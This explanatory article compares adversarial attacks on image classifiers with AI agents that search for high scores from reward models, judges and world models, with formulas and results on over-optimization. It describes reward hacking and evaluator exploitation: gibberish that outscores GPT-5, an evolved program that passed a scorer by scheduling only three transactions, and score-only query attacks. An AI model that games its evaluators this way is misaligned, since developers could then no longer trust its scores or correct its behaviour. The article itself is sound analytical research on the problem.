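# What adversarial attacks on classifiers imply for AI agents that search against learned evaluators

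## What are the two kinds of search being compared?

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a trained neural network gets wrong although the right answer is clear. Researchers have studied such inputs since about 2013, mostly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools, that works on a task over many steps, such as writing and running code, looking things up and drafting plans. Many agents attempt a task several times, score the attempts with a second network trained to grade them, and keep the one with the highest score. The grading network also makes errors, so a search for high scores may select an attempt that the network overrates instead of good work.

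Researchers noticed the resemblance between the two cases years ago. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treated fooling classifiers as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, applied the idea to AI training in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), arguing that a "main" system may exploit flaws in the "helper" networks that developers use to train or check it.

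### An attack on an image classifier

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave a photograph of a panda to the classifier GoogLeNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved each pixel value up or down by .007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

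They chose the direction of each step with a formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss that training reduces, which is large when the network's answer is far from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, and ε sets the step size. Adding η to the image moves each pixel in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely.

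Nobody relabels the altered photograph, so the classifier's answer counts as an error only if we assume the picture still shows a panda. The change is so small that this assumption is hard to dispute. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that a changed image has the same correct label as the original. They call the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong its error set, so an attack searches for a member of the error set within a permitted distance of a given image.

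Attackers differ in how much they know about the network. A gradient attack, like the one on the panda, uses the network's derivatives to choose each change, so the attacker needs the weights or a good substitute for them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes finding which direction makes "cat" more probable for a picture of an airplane, then changing the picture slightly in that direction.

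In a query attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs and chooses each new input based on the earlier ones. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes cases where the attacker receives the probability of every class, the scores of the top few, or only a list of labels. When probabilities are available, the method adds many small patterns of random noise to the current image, queries the classifier on each result, and weights each pattern by the probability returned for the class the attacker wants. The weighted sum approximates the gradient. With changes to each pixel value limited to 0.05, the method made the classifier assign test photographs to a randomly chosen wrong class 99.2% of the time, using a median of 11,550 queries. With labels alone, the success rate was 90% and the median rose to 2.7 million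 queries.

Many definitions also require a motive. OpenAI's article describes adversarial examples as inputs "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopt the same wording and add that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, not because of any special property of the input. Under that definition, an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone could never produce an adversarial example, however bad the error it found. This would rule out comparing the two searches, so the definition used here mentions only the search and the error.

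### Networks that grade

For some tasks, an ordinary program can grade the output. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), up to 100 coding agents work on problems where a scorer can check each attempt automatically, such as writing the fastest version of a piece of code. But no program can tell whether an essay persuades, or whether a software fix is the one the maintainers wanted. For tasks like these, developers use a learned evaluator, a trained network that scores outputs or plans as a proxy for their true quality. The score is the number or verdict the evaluator gives. True quality is how good the output is by the standard that the score stands in for, and evaluator error is the score minus the true quality. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between programmatic checks and learned evaluators in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning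 LLMs*, and call learned evaluators proxies whose validity depends on how developers train and use them.

The most common learned evaluator is the reward model, which learns from preferences or labels to score outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one on preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and training minimizes −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't determine what a score of 3.2 means on its own. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning given the steps before it, so it can show where a solution went wrong.

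A judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade outputs. It can be the same model that produced them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), several copies of a model attempt a coding task in parallel, and then the same model grades the attempts. Each attempt's score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each grade.

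A world model predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to, and the score then comes from the prediction. A narrow example is the model SWE-World, which *SWE-Master* (2026) uses to choose between software fixes: it reads the fix and the relevant tests, then writes a simulated test report and a predicted reward. (A planner that keeps whichever actions its world model rates best is, on one description, attacking its own model.)

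### Searching for a high score

In best-of-n search, an agent draws n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this method for school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained one language model to write solutions. This model is the policy, meaning the model that generates an agent's outputs or actions. They drew 100 solutions from it for every training problem, marked each correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. For a new problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one that the second model rated most likely to be correct.

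In one of their problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. Suppose a few of the 100 solutions leave out the "two", divide four dozen cookies instead, and get three each. If one of these is fluently written and scores 0.93, while the best correct solution scores 0.90, the agent submits "three". If true quality is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the evaluator error is +0.93 for the submitted solution and −0.10 for the best correct one. Selecting the highest score therefore favors solutions whose scores are too high.

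Some of that error can come from the labels. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a solution may reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still count as correct. They also estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious mistakes, and one of the three samples they print seems to be such a case. Tina has 36 cans of soda and her guests drink 9, 8 and 5 of them, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gives 11. A network trained on enough such labels would learn to give correct answers lower scores.

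Coding agents use the same procedure. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent writes 16 candidate fixes for each of 500 software problems, an evaluator scores each fix between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring fix is selected.

In best-of-n the scores have no influence until all the candidates are complete. Stepwise search uses them earlier, by scoring partial or intermediate results and building on the best. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a version for coding agents in which the evaluator compares several possible next actions before the agent takes one. There are a number of standard forms:

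- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each of them, scores the extensions, and discards all but the best.
- Tree search can go back to an earlier branching point. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known kind, spends most of its effort on branches that have scored well so far, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.
- Evolutionary search makes altered copies of high-scoring outputs, scores the copies, and repeats. The noise-and-reweight attack of Ilyas and colleagues comes from the same family of methods.

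In iterative revision, the agent has only one draft, which it rewrites in response to a critique or a low score.

These procedures put different amounts of pressure on the evaluator. Best-of-n uses only the scores, as a query attack does, but it ignores them when drawing the next candidate, so it is a weaker search than the attack on the image classifier. Stepwise search uses each round of scores to choose the next round of candidates, which makes it much closer to a query attack. It also makes scores that are too low more harmful. Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has discarded every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer, and that learned scores generally offer no guarantee against this.

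### How the parts correspond

| | Attack on a classifier | Agent searching against an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The image | The output or plan |
| What the search raises | Probability of a wrong class ("gibbon") | Score |
| Standard of correctness | True label ("panda") | True quality (does each person get six cookies?) |
| Limit on the search | Perturbation limit (.007 per pixel value) | What the policy can produce |
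| A harmful result | A panda labelled "gibbon" at 99.3% | A wrong solution with the top score |

Both searches vary the input to the network whose errors matter, because the agent's output is the evaluator's input. People sometimes say that agents search over outputs while attackers search over inputs, which can mislead. The searches differ in the space they cover and in where they start. The attacker starts from a given photograph and stays very near it, while the agent starts from a task and may submit anything its policy can write.

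An attack doesn't have to stay near a given input, either. Gilmer and colleagues list five degrees of freedom an attacker might have, ranging from changes no human could detect to any input at all. In one of their examples, the attacker makes an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a spam filter, so there is no original to stay close to.

We can compare the two goals by writing the score as s = q + e, where q is true quality and e is evaluator error.

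| Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|
| Maximize e(x′) over permitted changes x′ to a given input x, with q(x′) = q(x) | Maximize s(y) = q(y) + e(y) over the outputs y that the policy produces |

The attacker holds the true quality q fixed, so maximizing the error e also maximizes the score s. In the gibbon example, the score for the claim that the photograph shows a gibbon is the probability the classifier assigns to "gibbon". The claim's true quality is 0 before and after the attack, so the entire final score of 99.3% is error. The agent's search doesn't hold quality fixed, so a higher score may reflect a better solution, a larger error, or both. If the candidates vary a lot in quality and the evaluator's errors are small, choosing the top score mostly selects for quality. If the candidates are about equally good, it mostly selects for error, as the attacker's search does.

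The subtraction assumes that s and q share a scale, but training a reward model on comparisons doesn't ensure this by itself. This matters little for best-of-n, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this split in training, where a policy's weights change to earn higher scores, and not in search by a finished agent. It reports how often a stronger panel of graders rejected the evaluator's judgment that the policy had newly learned to satisfy a grading criterion. With the better of two evaluators, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. With the weaker evaluator, the score rose sharply while the panel's own score improved much less and levelled off. Over-optimization is the stage of a search at which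 the score still rises while true quality falls. Cobbe and colleagues suspected something like it in 2021, when they wrote of "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

There are four proposed reasons why findings about attacks might not carry over to agents:

- A gradient attack uses the evaluating network's derivatives, while an agent usually has only the scores.
- An attacker sets out to cause an error, while an agent may seek only a high score, like the robot arm described by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, which earned its reward by flipping a Lego block over instead of stacking it.
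- The classifier in a typical attack stays fixed, while developers can retrain an evaluator on the errors that a search turns up, as *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does.
- An attacker perturbs a given input in ways that rarely occur naturally, while an agent chooses among outputs that its policy is likely to write.

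## Why does directed search find errors that random trials miss, and does it need gradients?

A gradient attack can change the label a classifier gives a photograph within a few steps, while thousands of random changes of the same size usually don't. The geometry of the classifier's errors suggests that gradients explain only part of this difference, so an agent that sees only an evaluator's scores may also find errors that random trials miss.

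### How near the closest error is

Ford and colleagues work out the simplest case. Take a correctly classified photograph, and suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so that the error set is everything on the far side of a plane. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Let d be the distance from the photograph to the plane. Now add random noise, drawing the change to each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and the noisy image is an error exactly when that part is at least d. Whichever way the plane faces, that part also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. So the share μ of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong is

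μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of images wrong under noise of σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error lies at distance 0.23. (Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values.) The formula doesn't include the number of pixel values, n, but a typical noisy image lies about σ√n away, so its distance grows with n. With three pixel values, that distance is 0.17, which is nearer than the error. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a typical noisy image lies 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

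A distance of 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about 0.004, or one step on an 8-bit scale. The noise typically changes each value by around 25 steps, but nearly all of that change is parallel to the plane and has no effect on the answer.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from the formula. For each test photograph, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used a repeated gradient attack to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, most test points were close to the prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack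 aimed at that label found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 from the original. An attack that could aim at any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

The network that departed most from the flat-boundary prediction was adversarially trained, meaning that developers attacked it during training and taught it the right answers for the attacked images. Its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise would predict. It also made fewer errors in noise than the ordinary network, so a flat boundary would explain some of the added distance. A network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, did not fit the pattern at all. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes. Under noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Training can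 evidently remove the errors close to a clean input and leave more of them farther away.

The formula is exact only for a flat boundary, but a related bound holds for error sets of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network gets a share μ of noisy images wrong (with μ below one half), the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The best case is a half-space, for which the median distance equals this bound. The bound applies only to noisy images and guarantees nothing about the clean photograph to which the noise was added.

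A classifier can have a low error rate on random trials even when there are errors very close to its inputs. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Using a gradient attack, they found errors near about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these vulnerable images. When the perturbations could be up to five times as long as the successful attack on that image, only 2.6% of the vulnerable images were misclassified even once. At up to ten times the length, 41% were. For a standard ImageNet network, whose images have 150,528 pixel values, the figure at up to ten times was 2.5%.

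In their theory, the gap between directed search and random trials closes when typical inputs lie almost on the boundary, because random changes then often cross it too. An evaluator choosing between two answers of nearly equal quality probably faces such inputs, so ordinary variation in wording will sometimes make it choose wrongly.

### Three searches on the same slope

The gradient's contribution can be isolated with a score that is a linear function of 3,072 numbers. The score rises at a constant rate in one direction and doesn't change in any direction perpendicular to it. Each search may take one step of a fixed length, and a step in the direction of the rise increases the score by 1.

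A gradient search gains 1, for the cost of calculating one derivative.

A random step gains nothing on average. The ratio of its gain to that of an equally long step along the gradient is the cosine of the angle between them. In 3,072 dimensions, this cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018. A random step achieves at least a tenth of the gradient step's gain only about once in 70 million tries, because a tenth is 5.54 standard deviations above the mean.

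A measuring search has no access to the gradient either, but it tests the score before it moves. It picks 31 random directions at right angles to one another and checks the score a short distance forward and back along each. This takes 62 queries and gives the slope along each direction. The search then combines the directions in proportion to their slopes and scales the result to the permitted length. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that with q directions in d dimensions, the square of the gain averages q/d, and that no other use of the same measurements does better. Here the average is 31/3072, so the root-mean-square gain is √(31/3072) ≈ 0.10.

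So the measuring search gets from 62 queries what a single random step achieves about once in 70 million. A fairer opponent is best-of-n, which may also spend 62 queries and keep the best step:

| Queries | Best of that many random steps | Step in the measured direction |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 614 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 6,144 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

At 62 queries, best-of-n trails the measured direction by a factor of about two and a half. Its gain grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n, so a hundred times as many queries increase the gain by only about 60%. The measured direction improves with the square root of the number of queries until it matches the gradient exactly.

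The measuring search does not compute derivatives. It outperforms random trials because it uses the results of earlier queries to choose its last step. A gradient would supply the same information in one calculation, without those queries. Even a poor estimate of the gradient is useful, because the search can rescale it. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) derives that s random directions out of n recover, on average, a fraction s/n of the gradient. That fraction is only 1% here, but a full-length step in the estimated direction gains a tenth as much as an equal step along the true gradient.

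The odds of one in 70 million can also be compared with the results of Sutton and colleagues. A random change ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it only if at least a tenth of the change's length points toward the boundary. At those odds, 2,000 tries per image should succeed on fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 30,000, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the boundaries curve toward the image farther out, or the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error because it looked along only one direction for each image. Even so, random trials miss most of the errors that a directed search finds.

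### What it costs to search without gradients

Attacks on real classifiers can work even when the search direction is only roughly right. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single step against an ImageNet classifier, moving each pixel value up or down by .05. They used the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and a coin flip for the rest, so about 60% of the signs would have been correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The network misclassified more than 60% of the resulting images.

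Measuring the slope one pixel value at a time would have taken 268,204 queries on the tested classifier. The earlier noise-and-reweight attack needed 1,735 queries on average where it succeeded, and it failed on 22% of images within a limit of 10,000. That attack is provably close to the best possible for a search that starts with no information about the gradient. In practice, a search has some information, because the gradient at one step closely resembles the gradient at the step before, and neighboring pixels tend to have similar slopes. A method that used both regularities cut the average to 1,117 queries and the failure rate to 4.6%.

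For convex problems, where the surface has a single bowl shape, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) proves that a search using only function values converges more slowly than one with full gradients by a factor of at least √d, where d is the number of dimensions searched. This means it needs d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. If computing a gradient took as much computation as d evaluations, the two searches would need the same total computation. For a neural network, a gradient takes only a few times as much computation as a score, so an attacker who holds the weights has a real advantage. Evaluators aren't convex, so the theorem is at best a guide to how they behave.

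Some query attacks don't estimate gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one that makes random changes to the current image and keeps those that help. The paper distinguishes this from drawing random images within the permitted region. Both are random, but only the attack builds on changes that have already worked.

Many judges only pick the better of two outputs. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) shows that a search can still estimate the gradient from these choices. The paper assumes that a comparison is close to a coin flip when two options are nearly equal and grows more reliable as the gap widens, as in the sigmoid formula that developers use to train reward models. When one option changes slightly, its probability of winning changes at a rate proportional to the gradient, so repeated comparisons reveal the direction of improvement.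 With this noise, the number of comparisons needed grows with d², where d is the number of dimensions, and no method that relies on comparisons alone can do better. If the judge never makes a mistake, the number grows roughly in proportion to d.

Chen and colleagues also give a case in which error-free comparisons fail completely. In terms of prompts, suppose a judge compares two versions of an agent's instructions, each time on one of two types of question chosen at random. The new version is better on average if it gains 3 points on one type and loses 1 on the other, but worse if it gains 1 and loses 3. In both cases the judge reports a win on one type and a loss on the other, so no number of verdicts can show whether the new version is better.

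### Text has no small steps

Measuring a slope requires changing the input a little. Pixel values can be changed slightly, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "four" and "five". A language model converts each token into a vector, and an attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient for that vector. But a step along the gradient almost never lands on another token's vector, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as replacing a word.

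*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) adds that it is hard to define which changes preserve a text's meaning. At that time, attacks on text were clearly weaker than attacks on images, which could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any vision task. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) shows that finding the best set of substitutions is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, so there is probably no efficient general method. A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the most useful next change, still achieves at least 63% of the best possible effect, provided that each change helps less the more changes come before it.

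Gradients still have some use in text for shortlisting replacement tokens. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked six small language models to make a passage as improbable to the model as possible. At each chosen position, the attack used the gradient to pick 50 promising replacement tokens, then tried them directly and kept the one that did the most damage, if any did. This hurt all six models more than random tokens in the same positions did. The models were versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 with at most about 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to a current evaluator.

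Sometimes the search method hardly matters. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) found that the usual rules for preserving meaning allowed so few changes that attacks needed almost no optimization. Even a crude search can try most of them.

A search can also get around the lack of small steps in text by adjusting something else, as reinforcement learning does when it adjusts the weights of a policy to earn high scores. The policy's outputs are discrete, but the probability of each one changes smoothly with the weights, so each update can make high-scoring outputs slightly more likely. The searcher computes the gradients using its own policy, so it needs only scores from the evaluator.

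### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models rate highly. A language model wrote answers to ordinary user questions, and a fixed token substitution turned each answer into nonsense before the reward model scored it. Training compared eight answers to the same question and made those with above-average scores more likely. The search had no access to the reward model's weights or gradients.

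Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted a reward model built on Llama 3.1 that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, but also targeted a related model built on Qwen3. They ran the search with two substitutions and tested the results on 100 questions from a separate collection, with eight responses to each. The table gives average scores and the percentage of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question.

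| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Gibberish from search, substitution A | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish from search, substitution B | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

Anyone who used this reward model to pick the best answer would pick the gibberish, because 43.78 is higher than 17.48. The ratio between the two scores means little, since a reward model's scores have no fixed zero.

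Random tokens score low, so the reward model isn't simply giving high scores to anything unfamiliar. The low scores also suggest that independent random trials would have achieved little. Among eight random strings for the same question, the Llama-based model's lowest score averaged −4.16 and its highest −2.33, while the GPT-5 average is about 21 points above the random average. If the random scores follow a bell curve with that spread, a random string would need to score more than 30 standard deviations above the mean to match the GPT-5 average. Far tails rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so this is only a rough indication of how far the search raised the score.

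The substitution alone didn't produce the high scores. Before training, text under substitution B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens, and about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. The scores also didn't always rise steadily over the length of a response. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from substitution A short, the average score was below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

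*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* had already used reinforcement learning to search for readable answers that reward models score wrongly, guided by disagreement among several reward models. It found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeat the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

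Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't limit their search to natural language, so their experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary policy would ever write text like what the search found. It does show that a top-ranked reward model has very large errors and that a search can find them using only the model's scores.

### When independent sampling keeps up

In practice, directed search often gains much less than the linear example suggests. Evolutionary systems in which a language model edits high-scoring programs are perhaps the closest common equivalent of a query attack on a scorer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these systems with independent sampling on five optimization tasks.

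Researchers usually compare evolution with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs. This favors evolution, because showing the model earlier programs uses extra tokens. Each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent one. When both methods used the same number of tokens, sampling got about six times as many attempts. Evolution then won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of system and task, and finished slightly behind in one. The other three pairings were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible, and evolution won those by 23% to 28%.

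*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a similar result on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs, without favoring high scorers, did so on six. On one problem, widening the class of functions that the programs could search helped every method more than switching methods did.

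However, evolution's average lead over sampling on three of the five tasks rose from about 2% to 30% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5 mini. A larger budget would probably also have widened the gap in the main comparison, because sampling had nearly levelled off while evolution was still improving.

Two differences from the linear example may explain why sampling does so well. A random step in pixel space is unrelated to the score, whereas a language model's independent attempts already draw on what it learned about good programs. Having a language model edit a high-scoring program also uses the score less efficiently than measuring a slope does, because the score doesn't show which change would improve the program.

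These comparisons are mostly about finding good programs, though, and the little evidence they offer on finding a scorer's mistakes favors evolutionary search. On a task that involved scheduling 300 transactions, the best program from one evolutionary system scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample. It had scheduled only three transactions, and the scorer, an ordinary program, accepted this. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all exploited the flaw. When Oved and colleagues ran the programs again and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, evolution's best score was just 1.02 times that of independent sampling. Independent sampling had missed the flaw despite making about seven times as many attempts with the same number of tokens. But only 3 of 120 evolutionary runs ended with a program that exploited the flaw, and none did when Gemini wrote the programs,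 so this is weak evidence.

### What hiding the gradient does

Researchers have tried to protect classifiers by making their gradients useless, for example by compressing or randomly resizing each image before classification. Ford and colleagues examined a group of published defenses of this kind. Standard gradient attacks failed against these defenses because the gradients vanished, but other researchers later showed that the errors were still there. The defended networks did no better than undefended ones in random noise, so testing them in noise would have exposed the problem without any attack.

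Search can similarly exploit an evaluator that nobody can differentiate. Developers can block a direct gradient attack by keeping the weights private, rounding the scores, or using a judge that writes its verdict in words, but none of these measures removes the evaluator's errors. Coarser outputs make a search need more queries, but the noise-and-reweight attack usually succeeded even when the classifier returned only labels. Planners can also search a world model without using its gradients.

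How many scores an agent receives and how it uses them matter more than whether it has access to gradients. Picking the best of 16 software fixes takes only 16 scores, but revising a fix thousands of times in response to its scores would amount to a query attack, whether or not the evaluator was differentiable.

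## When does picking the highest-scored output start picking the evaluator's mistakes?

An evaluator that overrates outputs as often as it underrates them still tends to overrate the output it scores highest, because an output is more likely to come first if its score is too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term "winner's curse" to best-of-n.

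Because of the curse, an agent should expect its highest-scored output to be worse than its score indicates. That output may still be better than a typical one, so the search didn't necessarily do harm. Whether more candidates help depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed.

### A winner that disappoints but keeps improving

Suppose that true quality q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and that the evaluator error e is independent of it and normal with standard deviation σ. The score is s = q + e. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

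E[q | s] = s · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Let m be the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is m√(τ² + σ²), and its expected quality is

E[q of the winner] = m · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Since m keeps growing with n, so does the winner's expected quality. The table sets τ = 1.

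| Samples | Score, σ = 1 | True quality, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 3 | True quality, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.02 |

With σ = 3, nine tenths of the winner's score is error, but picking from 1,000 samples still gives a better output than picking from 100. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same kind of example to explain "regressional" Goodhart, the mildest way a measure can mislead someone who optimizes it. Over-optimization occurs only if expected quality falls as the score rises, at least among the highest scores.

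### Rare errors that outrank right answers

A very small number of severe scoring errors is enough to make best-of-n pick wrong answers. Suppose a policy answers correctly 30% of the time, and one output in 1,000 is a wrong answer with a feature that makes the evaluator score it above everything else. Among all other outputs, the evaluator ranks right answers above wrong ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n samples include a right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ. The last column repeats the calculation for a harder task, on which the policy is right 1% of the time.

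| Samples | Success, 30% right | Success, 1% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 16 | 98% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% |
| 240 | 79% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

On the easier task, success peaks at about 16 samples, and beyond about 1,200 samples the agent would do better to submit its first attempt. On the harder task, the agent needs about 240 samples to find a right answer reliably, and by then it has often found an overrated answer too. A developer who tested this evaluator on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably see no errors.

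*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The result depends on how quickly the evaluator's errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality, but with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores with no more true quality than the original policy had.

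The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. A tail describes how often errors of each size occur under a particular way of producing text, so this finding is compatible with the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. Reinforcement learning had trained a policy to produce that gibberish. An ordinary policy might not write anything similar in a billion attempts, and best-of-n can only pick from what the policy writes.

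### How far best-of-n can move from ordinary outputs

If the policy generates a certain output with probability p, the chance that it appears among n samples is at most np. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. For an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's outputs, the multiplier is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is close to n for outputs at the very top and, when n is large, close to zero for an average output.

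The overall shift can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that the search selects. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

because the logarithm of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winner. (If several outputs can have the same score, this is an upper limit.) The natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. Sixteen samples move the distribution by 1.8 nats, 1,000 by 5.9 and 60,000 by only 10.0.

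Picking the best of n samples raises the probability of any output at most n times, which also limits how much evaluator error the search can select. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures an evaluator by ε², its average squared error on outputs the policy ordinarily writes. The average squared error among winners is then at most nε², and the average size of the error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2 for 16 samples and 0.5 for 100. At 400 samples it reaches 1, the largest possible error, so the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs no longer guarantees anything about the winner.

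Their full bound on the loss compared with a good policy has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good output, and the second, √(nε²), grows with n. They also construct problems in which best-of-n loses about as much as the bound allows. Even with the best choice of n, the loss may shrink only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Cutting the evaluator's error to an eighth would then cut the loss of best-of-n only to a quarter.

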